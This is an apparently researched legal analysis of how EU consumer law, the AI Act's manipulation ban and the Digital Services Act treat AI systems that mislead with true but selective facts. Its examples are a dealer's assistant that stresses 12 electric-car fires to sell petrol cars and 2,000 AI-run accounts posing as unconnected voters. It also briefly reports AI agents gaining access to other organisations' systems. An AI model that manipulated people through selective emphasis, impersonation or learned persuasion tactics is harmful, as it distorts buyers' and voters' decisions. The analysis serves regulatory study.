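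The proposal would also widen the vulnerability test to include a serious misfortune or circumstance that impairs a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The wider test would help a buyer who has just lost a home to fire, but probably not one who is only anxious about fires. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such advertising does not contain one. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect consumers when AI agents are involved.

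Enforcement may change more than the definition of a misleading message does. The European Commission would be able to investigate some infringements that affect several countries and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. It could then investigate an AI assistant that dealers use across Europe as a single case, and collect enough conversations to look for a pattern.

### Why the political campaign falls outside

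None of these laws fits the 2,000 accounts that post about electric-car fires before a vote. The EU directive applies only to a trader's practices that are directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A campaign group that sells nothing is not a trader, and voting is not a transactional decision. Similarly, in the United States, the FTC Act concerns commerce and the Lanham Act's false-advertising rule covers commercial promotion. Misleading commercial speech has much less constitutional protection there than political speech.

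The number of posts is not why the directive excludes the campaign. Its definition of a commercial practice includes a "course of conduct", so if a dealer ran the same 2,000 accounts to sell petrol cars, a court could consider all 24,000 posts together without having to find any single post misleading.

A public purpose does not exempt an organisation either. In *BKK Mobil Oil* (2013), a German public health insurer warned members that they might have to pay more if they switched to another fund. It did not mention their special right to leave the new fund if that fund introduced an extra charge. The Court of Justice held that the insurer was a trader despite its public status. But the insurer was trying to keep customers, whereas the car-fire campaign has no product.

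The case would be borderline if a petrol-car manufacturer had secretly paid for the campaign. The manufacturer is a trader, and some of the voters reading the posts will also be choosing a car. But it could argue that the posts were mainly meant to influence the vote, and the directive's preamble excludes practices whose main purpose is something other than influencing decisions about products. A regulator would probably find it easier to challenge the concealed sponsorship than the accurate reports of fires.

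Lawmakers could not extend consumer law to political messages simply by replacing "consumer" with "voter". A car buyer who asks about fire risk has told the seller which facts matter. Voters deciding whether to restrict petrol cars may care about fires, air pollution, jobs or the cost of driving, and they disagree about how much each matters. An authority that ruled on which omitted facts were "material" to the vote would be deciding part of the political argument.

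## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

Consumer law covers the dealer's assistant but not the political campaign, because voters are not buying anything. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans manipulative AI in any setting, so in principle it can cover a vote as well as a sale. The ban can apply even when every claim is true. But the manipulation must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, so the ban probably doesn't cover either version of the car-fire example.

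### The conditions

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI practice when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which, as in consumer law, means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so changing what they decide.
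4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to the person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the decision and the harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission advises authorities to interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly because violating them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

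The first condition is easy to meet. The ban applies to providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, who use one in their work. The dealer is a deployer, and so is an organised campaign group, even one based outside the EU if people in the EU see its posts. An individual who ran the accounts as a hobby might not be covered, because the Act exempts purely personal use.

One difficulty in applying the ban to the campaign is that the AI system itself has to use the prohibited technique. If campaign staff choose the 12 fires and the posting schedule, and use a model only to reword each post, they can argue that they used the technique and the system didn't. That argument is weaker if the AI selects what each account posts and when.

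### Whether each technique needs a false statement

Subliminal techniques influence people without their conscious awareness, for example through text that flashes by too quickly to notice. The text could be true. The European Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people do not notice other content. An assistant that describes the 12 fires at length and gives both fire rates in its last line does something similar. A court would probably not call this subliminal, because the buyer can read every word and because a lot of ordinary advertising would then be subliminal too.

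Purposefully manipulative techniques don't have to involve a false statement either. The Commission describes them as techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or the situation people are in. One of its examples is a system that plays background sounds to make users anxious. The category depends on how a technique works on people, so true content doesn't exempt it. The ban can also apply when people notice the influence but cannot resist it. This category could therefore include some framing that creates no false belief. It might even include a campaign that makes a voter think of little except burning electric cars, even though the voter knows both fire rates.

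The definition of deceptive techniques comes closest to requiring falsity. These techniques involve "presenting false or misleading information" with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The words "or misleading" allow for accurate information, as they do in the Commission's 2018 definition of disinformation. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission notes that accurate information can be misleading under consumer law if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. That passage is about material distortion, so it supports this reading only indirectly, but it would be odd for the same document to use "misleading" in two different senses.

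A false statement is not always enough to trigger the ban. AI models sometimes "hallucinate", or make things up without anyone intending it. The Commission says this may not count as deception, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. So an assistant that mistakenly says electric cars burn more often might not be using a prohibited technique, while one that has learned to mention only the 12 fires might be.

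The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they improve its performance at its task. This would cover an assistant that learned from past sales to bring up electric-car fires. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided that the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The guidelines do not specify exactly how to distinguish learned from incidental behaviour, but a pattern that recurs across thousands of sales conversations would be hard to call incidental.

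### Distorting a decision

Unlike consumer law, the Act applies the material distortion test to all kinds of decisions. The European Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options and the risks and benefits of each. A buyer who has heard only about the 12 electric-car fires does not understand the risk of the petrol car, so the test is arguably met.

The impairment must be substantial, however, and the experimental evidence on this is mixed. When GPT-4o had to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it raised belief in them by an average of 4.55 points out of 100. A company could reasonably call that a minor influence. An authority could reply that an average can hide large changes in a few people, and that some purchases depend on a small difference. The authority would need only sufficient indications that the system is likely or able to distort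 decisions, not proof that anyone's decision changed, and scientific studies can supply those indications.

Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects. But the Commission allows them to take a specific person's point of view when the manipulation is so personalised that the average is of little use. This gives the parent with an unusual fear of fire more protection than consumer law does. If the assistant chose details that would mislead this parent and almost nobody else, an authority could still find material distortion.

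### Significant harm

The main types of harm that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The European Commission decides whether harm is significant by considering how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Injuries, deaths and the destruction of property can be significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort are too minor.

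A car fire would therefore qualify, but it has to be reasonably likely. Petrol cars in the example have four more fires a year per 10,000 cars than electric ones. For a misled buyer who keeps a petrol car for ten years, the extra risk is about

10 × 4 / 10,000 = 0.4 percent,

or 1 in 250. Few people would call that reasonably likely.

The result is less clear for an assistant that many dealers use. If it misled 10,000 buyers into choosing petrol cars, there would be about four extra fires a year among them. The Act covers harm to groups, and the number of people affected is relevant, so an authority could argue that significant harm to somebody was almost certain. But the fire rates cover all cars, and the petrol cars are probably older on average, so the rates may exaggerate the difference between new cars. The Commission also says that the effects on individuals must always be material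 and significant, and nearly all of these buyers would never have a fire. The case would probably fail, but by less than the figure for one buyer suggests.

For the political campaign, an authority would have to prove a longer chain of causes. A misled voter harms nobody unless the result of the vote changes, so the authority would have to show that the posts were reasonably likely to change it. It would then have to show that leaving petrol cars unrestricted was significantly harmful, which is the question the voters were deciding.

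An authority might argue that distorting a vote is harmful in itself, whichever side wins. The guidelines give this argument only limited support. They mention harm to society, including to democracy, mainly as something that can accompany and worsen the four main types of harm, so a distorted vote with no other harm is probably not enough for the ban to apply.

| Condition | Dealer's assistant | Political campaign |
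| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of an AI system | Met | Met if AI runs the accounts |
| Prohibited technique | Probably met, since the answer is misleading | Uncertain, since each post may be fair |
| Material distortion | Arguable | Hard to show, since voters weigh fires differently |
| Significant harm | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Causal link | Plausible from a transcript | Weak, since voters also hear many other arguments |

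The campaign would most plausibly meet the second condition through its disguise. The Commission treats impersonation as a deceptive technique, and 2,000 accounts that pose as unconnected people deceive readers about who is speaking. But the reports of fires would still not be misleading, and the problem of harm would remain.

Accurate statements can meet every condition of the ban when the stakes are higher. Suppose a clinic sells an unproven cancer treatment. Its chatbot accurately describes the side effects of chemotherapy and tells the true stories of three patients who chose the clinic's treatment and are still alive. It leaves out that chemotherapy cures most people with this cancer and that the clinic's treatment has never been shown to cure anyone. A patient who gives up chemotherapy after this conversation could die. The ban would probably apply even though every statement is true.

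### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban still requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require any of the three techniques or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor neighbourhoods. Such a system could fall under the ban even if the advertisements stated the interest rate correctly.

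This would rarely help the car buyers. A buyer who has just lost a home to fire is vulnerable, but not because of age or disability. The Commission excludes situations that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, though exploiting them may fall under Article 5(1)(a). The buyer might qualify if the fire had also caused serious debt, which can count as a specific economic situation. An assistant that exploited an older buyer's reduced mental capacity would be a clearer case, but an authority would again have to show significant harm.

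### Accuracy as a defence

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, and a company whose assistant makes only true statements would probably argue that the assistant is lawfully persuading people. The European Commission describes persuasion as appealing to reason and emotion while explaining the AI system's objectives, giving "relevant and accurate information" and leaving people able to judge it for themselves. The dealer's assistant does not meet this description, because its information about fires is accurate but leaves out the most relevant part.

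Companies can also cite their compliance with other laws, which the Commission treats as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that following EU data protection and platform law can help show compliance with the Act. The dealer would struggle to make this argument, because an answer that mentions only the 12 fires probably breaches consumer law.

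Accuracy is therefore not a defence in law, but in practice it will probably protect many systems. None of the Commission's worked examples is a system that misleads people only by choosing among true facts. Most involve impersonation, scams, hidden stimuli, addictive design or encouragement to do something dangerous. An authority looking for a strong first case would probably choose one that resembles these examples, especially since the Commission has told it to read the ban narrowly. An accurate answer is also harder to challenge than a false claim about fire rates, which anyone can check against the statistics, because showing that true facts misled buyers requires evidence about what the buyers believed.

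### Is the ban too narrow?

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the Act misses AI answers that are "not inaccurate" but still steer people through framing, selective emphasis or tone. One example is a chatbot that works product recommendations, with the correct names and prices, into an otherwise helpful answer. They say the Act misses such answers because it treats accuracy "as a proxy for non-manipulation" and connects manipulation only with human intent.

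Li and colleagues write that Article 5(1)(a) of the Act prohibits manipulation only where it is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful. The text does not support this description very well, because subliminal techniques are one of three alternatives, and the techniques may have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to be accurate, but nothing in it exempts an accurate system from the ban on manipulation.

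Li and colleagues have a better argument about the word "purposefully", which they read as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose. The Commission's guidelines adopt a looser reading, under which a technique qualifies if it objectively aims to manipulate. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could still adopt the stricter reading. Li and colleagues are also right that the harm threshold excludes most of the subtle influence they describe. A chatbot that recommends a slightly overpriced nutrition programme may be manipulative, but the buyer loses very little.

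*The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (Boine, 2025) also argues that the ban is too narrow, because it concentrates on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation and relies on flawed assumptions about human rationality. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) had earlier argued that the Commission's original proposal, which covered subliminal techniques but not manipulative or deceptive ones in general, was inadequate against systems that find and exploit weaknesses in individual decision-making. The final text is broader than that proposal, and the guidelines broaden it further by including techniques that people notice and techniques that a system has learned by itself. Much of the criticism about subliminal techniques is therefore out of date, but the criticism about harm still applies.

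Boine proposes defining manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". The definition doesn't require a false statement, and it fits the dealer's assistant well, which uses the buyer's concern about fire to sell a car that is more likely to catch fire. It is harder to apply to the campaign. Some voters who hear about the 12 fires would oppose restrictions on petrol cars anyway, because of jobs or the cost of driving, so the campaign is not working against anything they want.

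A third criticism concerns influence that builds up slowly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) discusses therapy chatbots that could worsen a user's mental state over months of individually unimportant conversations. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent such cases. The Commission tells authorities to consider cumulative effects and does not require the harm to appear quickly. The difficulty is more likely to be evidence, because an authority would need months of private conversations and some way to rule out other causes.

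There is still a good reason for the harm threshold. Without it, the ban would apply to any AI system that misled people into a decision, including a political one, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. Because the ban doesn't require falsity, it needs another limit to exclude ordinary one-sided argument, and the AI Act uses harm. As a result, accurate but misleading AI remains lawful under Article 5 when the damage to each person is small, even if it affects millions of people. Consumer law covers part of that gap for sales, but no equivalent law covers votes.

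### What labels add

Article 50 of the Act requires companies to disclose their use of AI, whether or not it manipulates people. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the article does not restrict what AI is used for. Providers must design chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

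Labeling the dealer's assistant as an AI would do little for the car buyer, who probably knows that already and still needs the fire rates. Krook cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust in a system. This is a reason not to rely on labels, but the evidence is too limited to show that they generally have this effect.

The campaign has more to lose from labels, because much of its influence depends on readers believing that 2,000 people are worried about car fires. Posts about an upcoming public vote concern a matter of public interest, so the campaign would have to label them as AI-generated or have someone review them. Review might not cost much, since one person spending 30 seconds on each post could read all 24,000 in 200 hours, or five working weeks. Such a quick check probably shouldn't count, but a campaign could afford a slower one.

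Pictures could cause the campaign more trouble, because the duty to label deepfakes does not have the same exemption for human review. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 treat realistic content as a possible deepfake if it shows something that could exist, even if the particular event never happened. An accurate report of a fire might therefore need a label if it includes an AI-generated picture of a burning car.

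The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also state that AI agents, systems that can act on their own, must disclose that they are AI and whom they act for. If the campaign's accounts talked to readers and followed this rule, readers would learn that one organisation was behind all of them. This would correct the false belief about how many people are speaking, without anyone having to judge the posts about fires. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July, but they become applicable only after formal adoption in all EU languages. A campaign that wants to hide its operator is also unlikely to follow the rule voluntarily.

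Labelling an AI system or its output as AI does not make it lawful under Article 5. The Commission considers labels a way to reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that a labelled deepfake or chatbot can still distort people's behaviour and fall under the ban.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into their products. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, lists harmful manipulation among the four systemic risks its signatories must always assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

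The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Deception is only one of the three means, so manipulation can meet the definition without a false statement. The definition also covers distorted beliefs, whereas Article 5 requires a distorted decision. It therefore fits the political campaign much better than Article 5 does, because the campaign is a deliberate attempt to change what a large population believes.

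However, the duty falls on the company that makes the model, and the campaign itself does not violate the code. The company has to consider whether its model could make such campaigns much more effective and, if necessary, add safeguards. It can do that well only if it tests for more than false claims. Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful manipulation is an obvious template for such a test, though its list of tactics would need to include the selective use of true facts.

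Li and colleagues object that the code leaves out hallucination and concentrates on risks that involve intent or coordination. The word "strategic" in the definition partly supports their objection. A general-purpose model that slanted its answers slightly, without anyone planning it, could change the beliefs of millions of users and still not fit the definition. The model maker's general duty to look for other systemic risks might cover this, but the code does not require a specific test for it.

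### After the Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of Article 5(1)(a) or (b). The main delays are to the rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The duty to add machine-readable marks was also delayed, to 2 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

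The Omnibus added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both have applied since 2 December. Neither requires proof of a distorted decision or significant harm, because lawmakers could describe the prohibited material precisely. They could not do this for misleading selections of true facts. A report of 12 electric-car fires might be misleading in a sales conversation but proper in a local newspaper, so a ban on such selections has to refer to their effects or purpose.

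The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the Commission's own enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office supervises AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. A national authority would therefore handle the case if a software firm built the dealer's assistant on another company's model, while the AI Office would handle it if the model's developer also made the assistant.

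No authority seems to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by early December 2026. The AI Office has started with the makers of general-purpose models, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

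A national authority that obtained the dealer's transcripts would have little reason to use them to bring the first Article 5 case, because consumer law covers the same conduct and does not require proof of significant harm.

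## The Digital Services Act

Consumer law and the AI Act do little about the political campaign's 2,000 accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on the platforms that carry the posts. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most other online services since February 2024. It could affect accurate but misleading posts through its rules on illegal content, systemic risk and interface design. Whether a statement is false can matter only under the rules on illegal content, and only in some cases.

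### Illegal content

Under the Act, content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of any member state, so a falsity requirement in a national law carries over into the Act. *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* (Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken, 2025) gives two examples of national laws. Malta makes it a crime to maliciously spread "false news" that is likely to alarm the public. Cyprus also prohibits false news, but the quoted wording extends to news that could "cause fear or worry among the public". Read literally, that could include an accurate report of a car fire. The European Commission has warned that overly broad criminal laws on disinformation threaten freedom of expression.

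Accurate content can be illegal. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists selling products in breach of consumer law as an example of illegal content. If the dealer ran the 2,000 accounts to sell petrol cars, the posts could be illegal, because a breach of EU consumer law does not require a false claim. The political campaign sells nothing, so its posts are probably legal in most member states.

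National courts and authorities can order a platform to act against illegal content, and Meta has reported receiving such orders under national misinformation laws. Anyone can also report a post to the platform as illegal. A platform that knows a post is illegal can become liable for it unless it acts quickly, and Ó Fathaigh and colleagues think this may encourage removals. But a report establishes that knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Working out whether an accurate post is part of an unlawfully misleading campaign would usually require such an examination, so platforms should be under less pressure to remove it than an obvious threat or scam.

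### Systemic risk

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have extra duties. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on:

- fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
- public debate, elections and public security
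- public health, children and people's wellbeing

The word "disinformation" appears only in the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Recital 84 advises platforms to consider lawful information too, and to pay particular attention to "misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation". Disinformation is only one example of such content, and the recital does not require a false statement, so a risk assessment can cover accurate posts.

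However, the recitals treat disinformation as a possible source of systemic risks, as Ó Fathaigh and colleagues point out, so misleading content is not a systemic risk in itself. Facebook would have to consider whether campaigns like this one have an actual or foreseeable negative effect on public debate or voting, but it would not have to decide whether the reports of 12 electric-car fires were false. This condition is much easier to meet than the AI Act's requirement of significant harm.

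Article 34 also requires platforms to analyse how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services affects these risks. That phrase describes 2,000 AI-operated accounts better than any of the language about misleading content, and it applies whether or not the accounts' posts are accurate.

The duty still falls on Facebook, not on the campaign. The campaign's success alone would not prove that Facebook had broken the law, because the Act requires reasonable precautions rather than perfect results. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for inadequate precautions, but it cannot use the Act to fine the people who run the accounts.

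Article 40 gives approved researchers the right to request platform data to study systemic risks. Allen, Watts and Rand needed Facebook's viewing data to estimate the effect of vaccine stories, and researchers could use this right to study AI-run campaigns in a similar way.

### What a platform can do about lawful posts

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform finds, with particular consideration for their effect on fundamental rights. It lists 11 types of measure and does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. Facebook could use several of them against the car-fire campaign:

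| Measure | Possible use | What Facebook would have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing recommendations | Limit how many posts about the same fire appear in one person's feed | Whether posts concern the same event |
| Context labels | Link posts about car fires to both fire rates | Which facts are relevant |
| Demotion | Show misleading posts to fewer people | Which posts mislead |
| Advertising rules | Refuse to promote posts unless the sponsor is named | Who is paying |
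| Marking synthetic images | Label realistic AI-generated pictures of burning cars | Whether a picture is genuine |

Changing recommendations looks like the best of these options against repetition, because Facebook could apply the same limit to posts about petrol-car fires. But if a manufacturer recalled a dangerous battery, the limit could also hide useful updates. Facebook could reduce that problem by limiting only near-identical reports of an old fire.

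Labels are more informative but require Facebook to choose the context. It can easily choose the fire rates for car buyers, but voters disagree about which facts matter.

The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend several of these measures, as well as educational games and videos that prepare users for misleading tactics. They also recommend making disinformation less prominent, and give "deceptive content that has been fact-checked as false" as one example. A platform that followed this example narrowly would not demote the campaign's posts, because each claim in them is true. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said platforms that depart from them must prove that their own measures work equally well.

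The largest platforms must also offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A voter who chose this option might see fewer posts picked to match their worries about fire, but could still see the same one-sided selection as everyone else.

### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement between the European Commission and online platforms. The signatories strengthened it in 2022, and it became an official code under the Act on 1 July 2025. Following the Code in full can count as an appropriate way to reduce systemic risk. Joining is still voluntary, and Twitter, now X, withdrew in 2023. But the Commission can consider an unexplained refusal to participate when deciding whether a platform has broken the Act.

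The Code does not require content to be false. It defines disinformation as "false or misleading content" that is spread to deceive or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. It also covers influence operations, in which people coordinate deceptive methods to influence an audience. The political campaign could fit both descriptions.

The 2018 version excluded "clearly identified partisan news and commentary". A campaign group posting the same 12 reports under its own name would have had a good claim to that exclusion, but 2,000 accounts posing as unconnected people would not.

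Signatories to the Code promise to let users report "harmful false and/or misleading information", to provide fact-checks and to stop people earning advertising money from disinformation. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues argue that the Code also leads to removals that the Act does not require. TikTok reported removing more than 250,000 videos in the EU around the 2024 European elections, and YouTube reported removing almost 19,000.

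These totals do not separate false videos from accurate but misleading ones. The platforms also removed the videos under their own policies, several of which focus on false claims. The Code's broad definition therefore does not guarantee that a platform will act against accurate posts.

### Interfaces that deceive or manipulate

Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An interface can break this rule without displaying anything false. For example, a site might make the button for accepting a service large and bright and hide the one for refusing. Such designs are often called dark patterns, and the DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that platforms were still using them.

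Article 25 concerns the platform's own design, so it does not apply to users' posts. Facebook would not break it merely by displaying the reports of the 12 fires, but could if its design misled readers about the accounts. In its case against X, the Commission objected to a "verified" badge that people could buy without a meaningful identity check. If the campaign bought such a badge for each of its accounts, readers would have more reason to believe that 2,000 real people were worried about car fires.

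Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by the 2005 consumer directive or EU data protection law. For example, consumer law covers a design that tricks someone into buying a subscription, and data protection law covers one that tricks them into sharing personal data. This exclusion avoids two sets of rules for the same conduct, but it could leave few practices for Article 25 to cover, because consumer law already covers most ways of misleading customers.

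The exclusion matters less for designs that affect public debate, because consumer law is poorly suited to them. A reader who trusts a stranger's badge, for example, is usually not buying anything. Article 25 may therefore be most useful where an interface misleads people about who is speaking or how popular an opinion is.

### Protections for speakers

A platform that acts against the campaign will probably make mistakes, because some of the people posting about electric-car fires will be real voters, and one or two may have owned the cars that burned.

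Article 14 requires platforms to explain their content rules clearly and, under paragraph 4, to enforce them with "due regard" for users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues suggest that this may oblige platforms to define disinformation clearly and to prefer less restrictive measures, such as labels, to removal. A platform whose rules prohibit only false claims would struggle to justify removing an accurate report of a car fire under those rules, however misleading it was.

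Under Article 17, a platform must give reasons when it removes or demotes a post. The duty does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as misleading advertisements posted in bulk, but the political campaign is not commercial. If Facebook demoted all 24,000 posts, it would generally have to explain each decision, though it could automate most of the work.

Users can then complain to the platform free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the process. If the complaint fails, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind either side. Early research found that platforms' explanations were often short and automated, leaving users unsure which part of a post had broken a rule. If a platform removed a car owner's true story about their own car, a useful explanation would have to identify the misleading impression or the missing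 fact, not just label the post misinformation.

### Cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows many investigations but few final decisions against social networks. These are the main steps against X, Meta and TikTok with known grounds:

| Company and date | Step | What the case concerns | Type of ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
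| X, December 2023 | Proceedings opened | Information manipulation, illegal content, the badge, the advertising archive and researchers' access | Misleading content, design and transparency |
| X, December 2025 | €120 million fine | The badge, the advertising archive and researchers' access | Design and transparency |
| X, January 2026 | New investigation | Risks from its AI model Grok and its recommendation system | Illegal content and design |
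| Meta, April 2024 | Proceedings opened | Deceptive advertisements, disinformation campaigns, coordinated accounts and demotion of political posts | Misleading content, coordination and design |
| Meta, October 2025 | Preliminary findings | Researchers' access and the design of reporting and appeal tools | Design and transparency |
| TikTok, August 2024 | Commitments accepted | Rewards for using the TikTok Lite app | Design |
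| TikTok, December 2024 | Proceedings opened | Election risks from recommendations, coordinated accounts and paid political content | Coordination and design |
| TikTok, December 2025 | Commitments accepted | The advertising archive | Transparency |
| TikTok, February 2026 | Preliminary findings | Addictive features | Design |

The Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta in April and July 2026 and against TikTok in July and November. Its list gives the dates of these findings but not their grounds. Preliminary findings do not settle a case, because the company can still respond.

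The Commission has not based a final decision against any of the three on whether users' posts were false. The part of the X case closest to the car-fire campaign concerns information manipulation, including whether Community Notes works. Users can add notes to accurate posts, so the Commission would not need to prove any post false. It opened that part in December 2023 and had not announced a decision on it almost three years later.

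The EU fined X for breaking its transparency rules, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. The United States is supporting a court challenge to the fine. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had meanwhile accepted X's plan to correct the violations.

The case against Meta also shows that a platform can face action under the Act for suppressing lawful posts. Meta had made political content less prominent in its recommendations, and the Commission suspected that this policy broke the rules on transparency, appeals and risks to public debate. Facebook would therefore risk a similar case if it responded to the car-fire campaign by quietly demoting everything about the vote.

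### AI chatbots

The Act now covers at least part of one major chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, calls ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act. The Commission was already investigating Grok, but as part of X.

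ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. It is less certain whether the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) reports that the designation covers "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the decision does not appear to separate the two parts, and argues that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. The Commission had not published the decision by early November.

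The difference matters for a voter who asks ChatGPT whether electric cars are dangerous. If ChatGPT searches the web and cites only reports of the 12 fires, OpenAI has to consider the risk of such one-sided selection. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that recital 84 applies directly to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. If ChatGPT gives the same answer from what it learned in training, OpenAI could argue that no search took place. The broader interpretation makes more sense because the voter might not notice whether ChatGPT searched, but the text of Article 34 leaves both interpretations open.

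OpenAI could use tests like JANUS in its risk assessment, since a check for false claims would miss this answer. Article 25 would not help much, because it applies to online platforms and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The systemic-risk rules do not cover the car dealer's own assistant, because it has far fewer than 45 million users.

### The dispute over lawful speech

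Critics worry that the duties on systemic risk are so vague that the Commission can use them to suppress lawful opinions. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023), in *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning*, object that the Commission is a political body, not an independent regulator. They criticise a 2023 Commission report on Russian disinformation, which treated anything published by a Kremlin-aligned party as a potential source of systemic risk. A party could count as aligned just for producing content that shared the Kremlin's narratives.

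One of the report's examples of problematic content was the claim that Europe would run out of gas in the winter, a prediction that nobody could have shown to be false when it was first made. Under the same approach, if the Russian government opposed electric cars, a voter's accurate post about an electric car fire might count as risky because it resembled that government's views.

The Commission has also put pressure on platforms without formal decisions. In October 2023, after the Hamas attacks on Israel, it wrote to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation, and asked for answers within 24 hours. Its examples included old pictures of unrelated conflicts, which may be genuine but mislead people about what they show. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues report that 28 organisations objected that the letters confused disinformation with illegal content and would encourage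 platforms to remove lawful posts. A platform that fears a large fine may well remove more than the Commission could lawfully demand.

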